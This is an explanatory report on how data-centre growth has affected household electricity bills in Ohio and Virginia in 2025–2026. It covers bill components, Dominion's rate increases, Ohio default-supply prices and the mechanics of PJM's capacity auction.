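# Data Centres and Rising Electricity Bills in Ohio and Virginia, 2025 to 2026

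## What makes up an electricity bill in Ohio and Virginia, and where do data centres enter it?

Data centres are buildings full of computers that store data and run software for services such as email, video and artificial intelligence. They use a great deal of electricity and have become the main source of new demand on the grid that Ohio and Virginia share. An organisation called PJM operates that grid's high-voltage network and wholesale electricity market across 13 states and Washington, D.C. Ohio's largest cluster of data centres surrounds Columbus, and Virginia's, the largest in the world, is in the counties west of Washington. Household bills in both states rose in 2025 and 2026. Residents, regulators, utilities and technology companies disagree about how much of that rise data centres caused and who should pay for the lines and power plants that serve them.

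### Units, rates and bills

A kilowatt (kW) measures how fast something uses electricity at a given moment. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) measures how much it has used, so a 1 kW heater running for an hour uses 1 kWh. A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. Households pay mostly by the kilowatt-hour. Grid planners worry more about megawatts, because wires and power plants have to be big enough for the peak load, which is the highest demand of the year. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) counts the highest level of demand even if it lasts only 15 minutes (*Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers*, 2026).

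A rate is a price per kilowatt-hour (kWh), and a bill is that rate multiplied by the amount used, plus any fixed fees. The average American home bought 10,791 kWh in 2022, or about 899 a month, according to EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?* At 16 cents per kWh, that comes to about $144 a month, which matches the average US bill for 2024 in EIA's *Residential electric bills in Hawaii and Connecticut* (2025). Households in Hawaii bought less electricity in 2022 than those in any other state, yet in 2024 they paid more than $200 a month because their rate was so high. A cold January raises bills even if rates haven't changed, so a rise in bills does not by itself prove a rise in rates.

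### The parts of a bill

*Understanding Your Ohio Electric Bill*, a guide from the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state office that represents residential customers, divides a bill into generation, transmission and distribution. Generation is the production of the power and typically makes up about half of an Ohio bill. Transmission carries the power at high voltage from plants to local substations. Distribution covers delivery from the substations to the house, along with meters, tree trimming, billing and customer service.

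The generation part of a bill covers two products, energy and capacity. Energy is the electricity a household uses, and its wholesale price changes hourly with fuel costs and demand. Capacity is a commitment to be available when the grid runs short. PJM pays power plants for that commitment, and pays some customers for promising to cut their use. A plant that runs only a few days a year can still earn capacity payments for the whole year.

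Household bills do not normally list capacity as a separate item. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Electric Bill Made Easy* lists four charges: a fixed customer charge, and charges per kilowatt-hour for generation, transmission and distribution. A jump in capacity costs raises the generation rate, as does a jump in the price of natural gas, so a household cannot tell from its bill which one caused the increase.

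Energy accounted for 71.5% of PJM's wholesale power costs in 2026, transmission for 13.8% and capacity for 13%, according to a breakdown from Penn State. The remaining 1.7% covered other costs of running the system. These shares cover all customers together and leave out local distribution, so a household's own split will differ. Capacity has attracted most of the attention in the argument over data centres, but it is a much smaller wholesale cost than energy.

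Bills also include charges that state law or a state commission has added, many of which utilities call riders. AES Ohio, which serves the Dayton area, includes charges for energy-conservation and renewable-energy programmes in every bill, according to its *Your home energy bill explained*. Canary Media's *Ohio utility customers pay for more than power* examined a 2019 bill from FirstEnergy, another Ohio utility, and found one rider that passed on PJM's transmission costs and another that repaid debt on fuel and power, much of it bought at least a decade earlier. A third made other customers cover discounts for homes with electric heating. Most such charges have nothing to do with data centres, which is one reason to look at the parts of a bill before blaming anyone for the total.

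### Two ways of paying for power plants

Ohio deregulated electricity in 1999, and its utilities deliver power but no longer generate it for most customers. A household can choose a competing supplier or join a purchasing group run by its town. Otherwise it receives the default supply, called the Standard Service Offer. AES Ohio's *Understand your bill* explains that utilities buy this supply through an auction run by an independent third party and overseen by the state commission. Bidders must cover what they expect to pay for energy and capacity, so higher prices in PJM's markets raise the default rate. The bill also shows a "price to compare", the figure a competing supplier has to beat. A household may find a better offer by switching, but competing suppliers face the same wholesale market.

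Virginia kept the older model, in which the utility owns power plants and state regulators decide how much of their cost customers must cover and how much profit the company may earn on top. Dominion Energy Virginia, the state's largest utility, has 2.8 million customers and more than 20,000 MW of its own generation, according to Blackwell (2025), in *Data Center Forecasting*. In November 2025, regulators set its allowed profit margin at 9.8%, below the 10.4% Dominion had requested, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers*. Even large users in Virginia have only limited rights to choose another supplier.

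Dominion's customers pay for its costs through base rates, rate adjustment clauses and fuel charges. Base rates cover the general cost of running the company and its grid, while rate adjustment clauses, Virginia's version of riders, pay for particular projects. Dominion relied on these clauses while its base rates were effectively frozen, and by 2020 they made up about 24% of a typical residential bill, according to *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth*, a study of Virginia and Texas from Harvard's Belfer Center. In October 2026 regulators let Dominion recover fuel costs through securitisation, a kind of borrowing that spreads a past cost over later bills, and customers will pay the interest. This was the second time since 2023, according to Paullin (2026) in *Virginia regulators approve Dominion’s fuel cost recovery, securitization*.

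Dominion's customers have some protection from market prices that Ohio households lack, because they pay for the utility's plants at regulated cost. But Virginia does not generate enough electricity for itself. The Belfer Center puts its 2023 imports at roughly 50 million megawatt-hours, about a third of its supply, and much of that came from plants farther west in PJM. Virginia households therefore pay for their utility's own plants and are also partly exposed to the regional market. Ohio households are exposed to the market too, but do not have to pay for a utility's next power station.

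### Who controls which charge

Federal and state regulators oversee different parts of the bill. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission and wholesale electricity sales, and approves PJM's market rules. PJM plans the regional network, forecasts demand, buys capacity and divides the cost of large transmission projects among the zones of its grid. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) and Virginia's State Corporation Commission (SCC) regulate what utilities charge customers in their states.

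| Part of the bill | Ohio | Virginia (Dominion) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and capacity | Bidders set the default price in an auction that PUCO oversees; PJM's markets shape their bids | SCC sets rates for Dominion's plants and approves fuel recovery; PJM's markets affect the cost of bought power |
| Transmission | FERC regulates rates; PJM divides regional costs among zones | The same, and SCC decides how Dominion's customer classes share the cost |
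| Distribution | PUCO sets rates | SCC sets rates |
| Riders and programme charges | State law and PUCO | State law and SCC |

Transmission costs are divided twice before they reach a Virginia customer's bill. For a regional line at 500 kilovolts, PJM charges half the cost to all its zones according to their share of demand, and the other half to the zones it expects to benefit. FERC requires the charges to roughly match the benefits. Once Dominion's zone has its share, the SCC decides how to divide the costs inside Virginia among households, shops, factories and data centres. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers* that in August 2026 the commission told Dominion to bill some transmission costs directly to the data centres concerned. The commission said it might later consider the same treatment for costs further upstream in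 the network.

A state commission can thus protect households in its own territory by shifting costs between customers, but it has little say over the regional price of capacity or PJM's transmission charges.

### How much power data centres use

At the July 2025 peak, data centres drew a metered 5,563 MW in PJM's Dominion zone and 1,726 MW in its American Electric Power (AEP) zone, according to PJM's report on the accuracy of its forecasts (PJM, 2026). The Dominion zone accounted for 68% of the large-load demand that utilities had reported to PJM, and the AEP zone for another 21%. Some zones supplied no historical data, so the true shares are probably a little lower.

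The Dominion figure is a fair measure of data-centre load in northern Virginia, where most of the zone's data centres are. It equals about 23% of the zone's 2025 summer peak, which the EIA gives as 23,905 MW. The AEP figure of 1,726 MW is a less precise measure for central Ohio, because the AEP zone includes Columbus but also AEP's utilities in Indiana, Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia. It is therefore better read as an upper limit on AEP's data-centre load around Columbus in the summer of 2025 than as an estimate of it.

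Other published figures measure different things. Dominion Energy Virginia's *2025 20-Year Data Center Forecast* (2025) covers only the utility's own customers and leaves out those of the cooperatives that share its zone, such as the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative. Data-centre demand among Dominion's own customers rose from 462 MW in 2013 to 3,584 MW in 2024, almost eight times as much. The company expected 4,149 MW in 2025 and projects 4,753 MW for 2026. The Belfer Center's figure for northern Virginia, more than 4,900 MW, is the operating capacity of the buildings. Another 1,000 MW is under development and over 5,000 MW is planned.

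DiGangi (2026) reported in *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase* that Dominion had 54.9 GW of data-centre capacity in its pipeline in October 2026, at various stages of contracting. More than 12 GW of that was under electric service agreements, the firmest stage. The total is more than twice the highest load recorded across the whole Dominion zone, so it should not be read as demand. Even signed agreements far exceed use. In 2024, Dominion's agreements covered 8,115 MW, but demand from its data-centre customers reached less than half of that. Some sites were still installing equipment, and customers may reserve more than they ever need. A pipeline can also shrink without any data centre closing. In Ohio, requests fell from 30 GW to 13 GW after the state adopted stricter terms for data centres, according to Inside Climate News.

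PJM nonetheless forecasts that summer peak demand will rise over the next ten years by an average of 5.4% a year in the Dominion zone and 5.3% in the AEP zone, Utility Dive reported. Those rates cover all customers, not just data centres. At 5.4% a year, peak demand would be nearly 70% higher after a decade.

Dominion's average data-centre customer needed 13 MW in 2013, which Inside Climate News equates to 3,250 homes. A typical one today needs 300 MW, which would equal 75,000 homes at the same 4 kW per home. The comparison is much higher when based on annual energy use. Blackwell puts data centres' load factor, the ratio of average to maximum use, at about 90%. At that rate, a 300 MW site uses roughly 2.4 million megawatt-hours a year, as much as 219,000 average American homes.

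Both comparisons are defensible. An average home draws only about 1.2 kW over the year, but it may draw several times that on a hot afternoon with the air conditioning on, and 4 kW is closer to that level. The choice between average and peak use also affects how a utility divides its costs among customers. A data centre with steady demand is assigned a smaller share if the utility divides costs by use at the peak than if it divides them by total kilowatt-hours. Consumer advocates in Virginia have objected to Dominion's method of dividing costs for this reason.

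### How much of the demand is AI

AI accounts for only part of data centres' electricity use, and the usual statistics do not show how much. A utility's meter records how much power a building draws, but not whether the computers inside are training an AI model, storing photographs or processing a payroll. Dominion and PJM both report data centres as one category. Other sources group AI with other uses. Reuters (2026), for example, summarising an EIA outlook, attributed much of the growth in US demand to data centres "dedicated to artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency", without separating the two.

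Dominion's data-centre customers already needed 2,767 MW in 2022, two-thirds of what the company expected for 2025, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of 2022. Northern Virginia's cluster grew out of the early internet, and the Belfer Center cites some estimates that 70% of the world's internet traffic passes through it. Most of the existing load therefore has roots in cloud computing and ordinary online services. This comparison is rough, and the growth since 2022 does not equal AI's share, because operators can convert older buildings to AI work and some of the added demand has nothing to do with AI.

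AI probably accounts for a larger share of the growth in data-centre demand than of the total, and a still larger share of the very large projects. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that most data centres are small or medium-sized and affect the grid much as other commercial customers do. A disproportionate share of the planning problems comes from "hyperscale" campuses, which can approach a gigawatt and often connect directly to the transmission network. In March 2026, Consumer Reports showed 3,069 operating data centres in the United States and 68 hyperscale ones using at least 50 MW each. Demand at Dominion is similarly concentrated, with seven of its 54 data-centre customers accounting for 72% of data-centre demand in 2025.

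Whether a data centre runs AI or something else makes little difference to a household bill, because a megawatt of video streaming needs the same wires as a megawatt of AI. The distinction does matter for claims about the cause. AI must have added less to bills than data centres as a whole, so an estimate for data centres can't be used as an estimate for AI.

### How a new data centre reaches a household bill

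A data centre pays for its own electricity. It can still change what its neighbours pay, and four routes lead to a higher bill.

**Capacity.** PJM buys enough capacity to cover the demand it forecasts, and when supply is tight a higher forecast raises the auction price for every customer. A data centre in Virginia can therefore raise the price of capacity for a family in Ohio. Cathy Kunkel of the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a think tank that favours sustainable energy, told Romer (2026) of NPR that the demand is there and "the supply is maybe not". Supply is slow to respond because a new power plant can wait four or five years just to connect to the grid, whereas a hyperscale data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, according to the Belfer Center.

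**Energy.** Grid operators run the cheapest available plants first. When demand rises, they turn to a more expensive plant, whose cost tends to set the wholesale price for everyone in that hour. Data centres run day and night, so they add to demand in far more hours than air conditioning does. Higher wholesale prices reach Ohio households through later default-service auctions, and Dominion households through the cost of fuel and purchased power.

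**Transmission.** Large sites need substations and high-voltage lines, and their power may come from hundreds of miles away. PJM's 2025 transmission plan includes about $7.16 billion of investment in Virginia projects, according to PJM's *2025 Virginia State Infrastructure Report* (2026). Not all of that is for data centres. A new line often makes supply more reliable for other customers too, so its cost is hard to divide.

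**Generation.** Where a utility owns its power plants, it may build new ones for data centres and recover the cost from all its customers. The risk to those customers is greatest if the demand fails to appear. An analysis from the University of Florida describes how a regulator may approve a plant based on a data centre's plans, only for the data centre never to open or to use less power than expected, leaving other customers with the cost. This is mainly a problem in Virginia. In Ohio, private investors carry more of the risk of an unneeded plant, but a shortage of plants raises the market prices that households pay.

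A data centre can also lower other customers' bills by sharing a utility's fixed costs. Poles and wires, for example, cost about the same however much power flows through them. Suppose a utility has $100 million a year in fixed costs and sells 1 billion kWh, so it must charge 10 cents per kWh to cover them. A data centre of about 32 MW then buys another 250 million kWh a year. If the existing wires can serve it, the charge falls to 8 cents for everyone. If it needs new equipment that costs $50 million a year, and the utility spreads that cost over all its sales, the charge rises to 12 cents. If the data centre pays the $50 million itself, the charge per kWh is still 8 cents. Households break even, with the charge staying at 10 cents, when the shared cost of new equipment is $25 million a year.

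## How much have bills risen, and which charges rose?

The average American household paid 16.48 cents per kWh in 2024, or $142.26 a month, according to EIA data in the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*. EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) puts the August 2026 price at 18.16 cents, up 3.4% from a year earlier. EIA divides utilities' revenue from households by the kilowatt-hours sold to them, so these prices include fixed charges and riders.

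Households also bought 7.9% more electricity in August 2026 than in August 2025, when the weather was cooler in most states. Together, the higher price and the extra use raised household spending by about 12%, and more of that increase came from use.

### Average rates in Ohio and Virginia

In 2025 households paid an average of 16.96 cents per kWh in Ohio and 15.28 cents in Virginia, according to Rate Intel's *Electricity prices by state*, which uses EIA data. Both averages were lower than in the three other PJM states it compares, Pennsylvania, Maryland and New Jersey, where households paid 19.3 to 22.63 cents. An Ohio household using 846 kWh a month, roughly the state average, would have paid about $143. In Virginia, 1,000 kWh would have cost about $153.

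Electricity prices in the five states rose by between 27% and 48% from 2019 to 2025, while US consumer prices overall rose by about 26%. Electricity prices therefore barely outpaced inflation in the state with the smallest increase, and rose by about 17% in real terms in the state with the largest.

Virginia's prices rose faster towards the end of 2025. The average household price in October was 16.36 cents, up 10.6% from 14.79 cents a year earlier, according to YCharts' *Virginia Electric Utility Residential Retail Price* (2025).

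The much larger state increases reported in the news for February 2026 are a poor guide to what happened to household rates, because they are averages across all customers, including factories, offices and data centres. Facilities Dive (2026) reported that the average price of electricity was 26.3% higher than a year before in Virginia and 21.9% higher in Ohio, compared with 9% nationally. The national increase for households alone was 7.4%. Some large users in Virginia pay rates that follow PJM's wholesale prices, so an expensive winter raises their bills sooner than it raises household bills.

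The record of Dominion's bills is longer and more consistent because Virginia's regulators track the cost of the same 1,000 kWh a month. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Status Report* (2025) provides the figures in the table below up to October 2025, and Clean Virginia's *New Dominion Rate Hikes Underscore Need for Reforms to Protect Virginia Families* (2026) provides the last row. The right-hand column adjusts for inflation with the US consumer price index.

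| Date | Dominion bill for 1,000 kWh | In July 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | $90.59 | about $140 |
| May 2020 | $116.18 | about $146 |
| July 2024 | $141.17 | about $145 |
| July 2025 | $149.92 | $149.92 |
| October 2025 | $159.57 | |
| July 2026 | above $180 | |

The bill rose by 65% between 2007 and 2025 while consumer prices rose by about 55%, so the real increase was only about 7% over 18 years. Clean Virginia, an advocacy group that campaigns for tighter regulation of utilities, nevertheless describes the rise as far outpacing inflation. The bill then rose by roughly 20% between July 2025 and July 2026, and general inflation can explain only a small part of that increase.

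Dominion serves about two-thirds of the customers in the commission's count. Appalachian Power, which has 550,000 customers in Virginia, charged $173.63 for 1,000 kWh in July 2025, $23.71 more than Dominion. That bill had risen 161% since 2007 but only $1.54 in the latest year. One reason for the difference between the two utilities' bills is transmission, which cost an Appalachian Power household $36.46 a month and a Dominion household $19.39, including the part charged through Dominion's base rates.

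### Ohio's June increases

Ohio's default supply price usually changes on 1 June, when PJM's delivery year begins and new supply contracts start. The next table shows recent changes at three utilities. The June 2025 figures come from Ohio Energy Ratings' *AES and Duke PTC Rates Jump This Month*. The 2026 figures come from ElectricityPlans, a price-comparison site, and Terpstra's *Duke Energy Ohio Rate Increase* (2026).

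| Utility | Date of change | Old price per kWh | New price per kWh | Effect on 1,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES Ohio | June 2025 | about 8.58¢ | 9.45¢ | +$8.70 |
| Duke Energy Ohio | June 2025 | about 7.95¢ | 10.45¢ | +$25.00 |
| Duke Energy Ohio | June 2026 | 10.08¢ | 10.70¢ | +$6.20 |
| AEP Ohio | June 2026 | 9.94¢ | 10.12¢ | +$1.80 |
| AEP Ohio | July 2026 | 10.12¢ | 10.97¢ | +$8.50 |
| AEP Ohio | October 2026 | 10.97¢ | 10.19¢ | −$7.80 |

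(Ohio Energy Ratings prints AES Ohio's increase as .0087 cents, but the figure only makes sense in dollars.)

Duke's generation charge rose four times as much in June 2025 as in June 2026. A household on default service that used 1,000 kWh paid about $79.50 for generation in May 2025, $104.50 in June 2025 and $107.02 in June 2026. That is an increase of about 35% in just over a year, despite a small fall between the two rises.

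AEP Ohio changes its default price six times a year, so the size of the increase depends on which months are compared. The July 2026 increase was nearly five times as large as the June one, but in October the price fell to only slightly above its June level. At average Ohio use, the supply charge was almost $93 a month at the July price, compared with about $85 in June, according to Ohio Energy Ratings' *Ohio Price to Compare Round Up*.

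FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities also filed higher default prices for the year starting June 2026. All these changes affected only the supply part of the bill. Households with a fixed-price contract from a competing supplier did not pay the new default price, though they could be offered higher prices when their contracts ended.

Terpstra links Duke's 2026 increase to its charges for both energy and capacity. A much higher PJM capacity price took effect in June 2025. But gas was getting more expensive at the same time, so the size of the June increase in bills alone cannot show how much of it came from capacity.

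Delivery charges in Ohio are likely to rise later. Duke has asked for a distribution increase that would add about $8.32 a month to a typical bill from 2027, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Duke Energy Wants to Raise Your Electric Bill*. FirstEnergy has asked for three yearly increases, also starting in 2027. By the third year, a household using 1,000 kWh would pay an extra $12.78 a month at Ohio Edison, $15.45 at the Illuminating Company and $15.90 at Toledo Edison, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *FirstEnergy Wants to Raise Your Electric Bill* (2026). These increases would start too late to explain the rises of 2025 and 2026, but for some households they would be larger than the latest rise in the default price.

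### Dominion's bill, line by line

Dominion's best-known increase came in November 2025, when regulators approved its first rise in base rates since 1992. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) added about $11.24 a month to a typical household bill in 2026 and will add another $2.36 in 2027. Dominion had asked for $14.73 and $4.84, but the commission cut the combined increase by about 30%, partly because it thought some of the company's spending forecasts were too high. The order also created a separate rate class for very large users.

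Several smaller increases had already taken effect. The next table compares the same 1,000 kWh bill in July 2025 and July 2026. The 2025 figures come from the Virginia State Corporation Commission's status report. The 2026 figures use the approved base-rate increase and the fuel charge reported in *Another Data-Center-Driven Rate Increase from Dominion* (Saller, 2026), and otherwise assume that Dominion received the rider changes it requested.

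| Charge | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | $70.41 | $81.65 | +$11.24 |
| Fuel and purchased power | $29.68 | $37.65 | +$7.97 |
| Repayment of older fuel costs | $3.45 | $2.91 | −$0.54 |
| Transmission rider | $9.69 | $11.79 | +$2.10 |
| Offshore wind | $8.63 | $11.23 | +$2.60 |
| Renewable energy certificates | $4.69 | $7.68 | +$2.99 |
| Solar projects and contracts | $3.67 | $6.87 | +$3.20 |
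| Nuclear relicensing | $1.29 | $3.48 | +$2.19 |
| New gas plant and small-reactor work | $0.00 | $0.89 | +$0.89 |
| Other generation | $7.56 | $7.56 | $0.00 |
| Grid upgrades and buried lines | $6.24 | $6.24 | $0.00 |
| Coal-ash clean-up | $2.53 | $2.40 | −$0.13 |
| Energy efficiency | $1.55 | $1.59 | +$0.04 |
| Rural broadband | $0.53 | $0.53 | $0.00 |
| **Total** | **$149.92** | **$182.47** | **+$32.55** |

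The requested changes appear close to what customers paid. With the changes due by September 2025, the total is $159.59, two cents more than the October bill the commission reported. Adding those due by January brings it to $171.30. *Fuel Price Spike Hits Your Dominion Bill Next. Pow!* (Haner, 2026) puts the bill in Henrico County at the start of 2026 at $171.51, including local taxes. The solar charge is the least certain, because another passage in the commission's report implies that it started at $6.30, not $3.67, which would make the July 2026 total $2.63 higher.

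Base rates account for about a third of the $32.55 increase. Another third comes from charges for wind, solar, renewable certificates, nuclear plants, efficiency and coal ash. These charges mostly result from state law or the upkeep of older plants, and have little direct connection with data centres. The rest is mainly fuel and purchased power, with a smaller amount for transmission. Data centres are one of many things that can affect fuel, transmission and base rates.

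Dominion's base rates include the capacity it buys through PJM, which makes them harder to interpret. The company wanted to move that cost to the fuel charge, so a Dominion Energy Virginia press release announced a base-rate increase of $8.51 for 2026, while the commission described the request as $14.73. Dominion sought $458 million for 2026 if the commission agreed to the move and $822 million if it did not. Purchased capacity therefore made up $364 million, or 44%, of the larger request.

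The commission refused to move the cost, saying that this would change when customers paid but not the total amount. The approved increase therefore covers a cost that depends on PJM's capacity market as well as ordinary costs such as wages and equipment. The $11.24 should not be attributed entirely to either data centres or inflation.

### Wholesale energy and capacity

PJM's total wholesale cost rose 76%, from $77.78 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2025 to $136.53 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets. *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (Marshall, 2026) reports that capacity costs rose by 398% and transmission costs by about 5%.

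The 398% increase in the cost of capacity was from a small base. If capacity's 13% share in Penn State's breakdown also holds for the first quarter, capacity cost about $17.75 per megawatt-hour, up from about $3.56 a year earlier. Capacity would account for about $14 of the $58.75 increase, transmission for about $1, and energy for nearly all of the remaining $44.

By this estimate, energy accounts for roughly three-quarters of the increase and capacity for one-quarter. Marshall's headline attributes the whole 76% to data centres, but those three months included Winter Storm Fern, which drove up demand for heating in January. Data centres raise energy prices as well as capacity prices, so their contribution isn't limited to capacity's share, but one stormy winter is a weak basis for estimating it.

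Wholesale energy prices in PJM later fell. In August 2026 they were near the bottom of their range for the previous twelve months, although they still varied between $37 and $150 per megawatt-hour, according to EIA.

Because of Ohio's default auctions and Dominion's own power plants, a rise in wholesale costs reaches households slowly and only in part.

### Gas prices, cold weather and fuel debts

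Gas-fired plants often set the wholesale price of electricity, so it tends to rise and fall with the price of gas. Utility Dive reported that gas at Henry Hub, the main US benchmark, cost $3.79 per million British thermal units in November 2025, 88.5% more than a year earlier. By August 2026 the price had fallen to $2.76, its lowest in twelve months.

Dominion's customers did not see a matching fall in their bills. Each spring the company estimates its fuel costs for the year starting in July, and the fuel charge is based on that estimate. If the estimate is too low, customers make up the difference later. Dominion earns no profit on the fuel. For the year to June 2026, Dominion expected to spend $3.5 billion on fuel and spent $4.4 billion, according to WVTF's *Dominion ratepayers on the hook again as give turns into take* (2026). The shortfall to be recovered from customers was $922 million.

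Collecting that sum in one year would have cost an average household about $21 a month. Regulators instead approved a securitisation that spreads the payments over seven years. The commission's staff estimated that a household would pay about $3 a month, or $258 in total, compared with $252 under the one-year plan. A similar arrangement for costs from 2022 and 2023 still adds about $2.90 a month. IEEFA's *Dominion fuel cost securitizations obscure the real cost of gas generation* (2026) argues that these plans hide how expensive gas-fired power is. The plans also make bills harder to interpret, since part of what a household pays in 2030 will be for fuel that Dominion burned in 2025.

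Dominion blamed the latest shortfall on Winter Storm Fern, gas prices and soaring demand for power. Carol Myers, an accountant on the commission's staff, testified that the company had failed to account for fast-growing electricity use, especially among northern Virginia's data centres. Haner also cites the US war with Iran. These explanations are compatible, because a storm costs more when a utility already has to buy a lot of power from the market. Fuel costs are therefore at least partly related to data centres.

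The growth in Dominion's total fuel spending also exaggerates the effect on households. Spending on fuel and purchased power rose from about $1.7 billion in 2020 to $4.4 billion in 2025, an increase of almost 160%. According to Saller, the fuel charge rose from 2.045 cents per kWh in 2021 to 3.765 cents in July 2026, an increase of 84%. The periods differ slightly, and the bonds keep some costs out of the current charge. But the charge also rose less than total spending because Dominion sold more electricity, and the data centres that bought much of the extra electricity paid fuel charges too.

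### Equipment, wages and old wires

Utilities have had to pay more for labour, materials and borrowing, whoever their customers are. A Dominion spokesman told WTKR (*Dominion Energy's price hike was approved for 2026*, 2025) that labour and most equipment had become more expensive. Dominion Energy's customer page also mentions the expiry of a fuel credit that had held bills down.

*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lists inflation, volatile gas prices and the replacement of ageing equipment among the main reasons for higher rates across the country. The consultancy E3 produced the study, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for it and reviewed it before publication. These causes are real, but a national list cannot show how much each added to a bill in Columbus or Richmond.

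Dominion's rider for grid upgrades and buried lines cost a household $6.24 a month in July 2025, and the company had no increase to it pending at the time of the commission's report. Work on the local grid is a substantial part of the bill, but this rider does not help explain the following year's jump. Base rates also cover other spending on poles and wires, which may have contributed.

### Utility profits

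Regulators now allow Dominion a 9.8% profit on the money shareholders have invested, up from 9.7%. Clean Virginia's witness in the case had recommended 6.01%. The 0.1-point increase made little difference to bills. Dominion's investment in its system, called its rate base, was about $40.5 billion, and shareholders finance roughly 52% of it. An extra 0.1% on that share comes to about $21 million a year before tax, compared with a base-rate increase of $565.7 million for 2026.

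Profits can still push bills up in other ways. Dominion reported a return of only 7.77% for 2023 and 2024, so part of the new revenue brings its earnings closer to the allowed level. In its third-quarter 2026 results, Dominion attributed a $137 million increase in net income to the higher rates, according to DiGangi.

Dominion's rate base is also growing, and the company told investors that it could reach $68 billion by 2029. At the same return and share of shareholder finance, annual profit would rise from about $2.1 billion to $3.5 billion. More customers and sales would help to pay for this, and some of the investment is for data centres, so the profit is not a cause of higher bills wholly separate from data centres. But a utility that earns a return on what it builds has a reason to prefer building, whatever the source of demand.

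### Coal subsidies and clean-energy charges

Ohio households subsidised two coal plants from the 1950s, one of them in Indiana, under a 2019 law called House Bill 6. The charge was capped at $1.50 a month for a household, and a later law, House Bill 15, ended it in August 2025. Ending the charge slightly lowered bills, so the subsidy cannot explain why they rose afterwards.

Virginia's clean-energy charges are much larger. The lines for offshore wind, renewable certificates and solar rose from $16.99 in July 2025 to about $25.78 a year later. That increase of $8.79 was larger than the rise in the charge for current fuel. The Virginia Clean Economy Act, a 2020 law, requires Dominion to obtain a growing share of its power from renewable sources. Without the wind and solar projects, customers would save less than the amount of these charges, because Dominion would have had to spend more on fuel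 or purchased power.

Another climate charge may be added to bills. In July 2026, Virginia rejoined the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market in which power plants must buy permits for their emissions. Dominion has asked to recover the cost from customers, which would add as much as $13 a month to bills, according to *Dominion asks SCC to recoup RGGI costs from customers* (Heckt, 2026). Dominion projects total costs of about $1.18 billion for the coming year and the months since Virginia rejoined. Lawmakers have set aside money for a bill credit to offset some of this, and in November 2026 the commission was still considering how to apply it.

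## How does data-centre demand raise capacity prices for every customer?

PJM buys capacity for most of its region in a single auction and usually pays every seller the same price. When data centres add to the demand forecast, that price can rise out of proportion to the new demand, because of how PJM sets it and because power plants take so long to build.

### How the auction works

PJM starts by forecasting peak demand. Its models use past metered demand, weather, economic growth and trends in equipment such as solar panels and electric vehicles. Utilities then report large changes that the models may have missed. Most forecast data-centre demand enters at this stage, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) lists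 a forecast peak of 165,954 MW for 2028/2029.

PJM then works out how much capacity it needs above that peak to keep expected shortages to one day in ten years. It does this by simulating 40,300 years of operation, using 31 years of weather records. For 2028/2029 it needed plants with a combined output 20% above the forecast peak, or about 199,100 MW.

No plant is always available, so PJM counts only part of each one's output as capacity. In the auction for 2027/2028, a 100 MW battery that could run for eight hours counted as 70 MW. After such discounts, the 199,100 MW of plants needed for 2028/2029 equalled the reliability requirement of 156,013 MW. The requirement is lower than the forecast peak only because it is measured in discounted megawatts, as are the auction results below.

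Ordinary customers don't bid in the auction, so PJM draws a demand curve on their behalf. In the latest version, PJM pays the maximum price if supply is 99% of the requirement or less. The price then falls in a straight line to half the maximum at 101.5%, and in another straight line to zero at 106%. The maximum depends mainly on the estimated cost of building a new gas plant.

Power plants, and customers willing to cut their use, then offer capacity at a price. Most existing plants must take part, which stops owners from creating a shortage by holding some back. A few large owners could still push up the price, so PJM limits offers from existing plants to roughly what it costs to keep them open another year, minus what they should earn from selling energy.

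PJM accepts offers, starting with the cheapest, until supply meets the demand curve. Every accepted seller receives the price at that point. Troutman Energy Report explains that if the offers run out before they reach the curve, PJM extends the supply line straight up from the last offer and uses the price where it meets the curve. In a shortage, the demand curve sets the price, which can be far above the highest offer.

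A nuclear plant that opened fifty years ago receives the same price as a new gas plant. Supporters argue that this encourages owners to offer capacity at its true cost, because a higher offer risks losing the sale. If PJM paid each owner its asking price, owners would try to guess the highest price PJM would accept and ask for that. Critics object that a price high enough to attract a few new plants also increases payments to all the old ones. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that new supply would receive only 7% of the $163 billion in capacity payments projected through 2033.

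### Why a small rise in demand can multiply the price

Suppose the reliability requirement is 150,000 MW, the maximum price is $500 per megawatt-day, and plants offer 152,250 MW at low prices. Supply is 101.5% of the requirement, so the price is $250 and a year's capacity costs $13.9 billion. New data centres then raise the requirement by 1%, to 151,500 MW. The same plants now cover only 100.5% of it, and the price rises by 40%, to about $350.

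The total cost in this example rises to $19.5 billion. The data centres pay about $0.2 billion of that for their own share of the capacity, and everyone else pays about $5.4 billion more than before for the same power plants.

The effect is much smaller when there is plenty of unsold capacity, because higher demand then brings in the next cheapest plant and the price barely moves. PJM had plenty until recently. For 2024/2025, plants and customers offered about 8,530 MW more than PJM bought, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The unsold amount fell to 1,020 MW for 2025/2026 and then to 816 MW for 2026/2027, which was less than 1% of what PJM bought.

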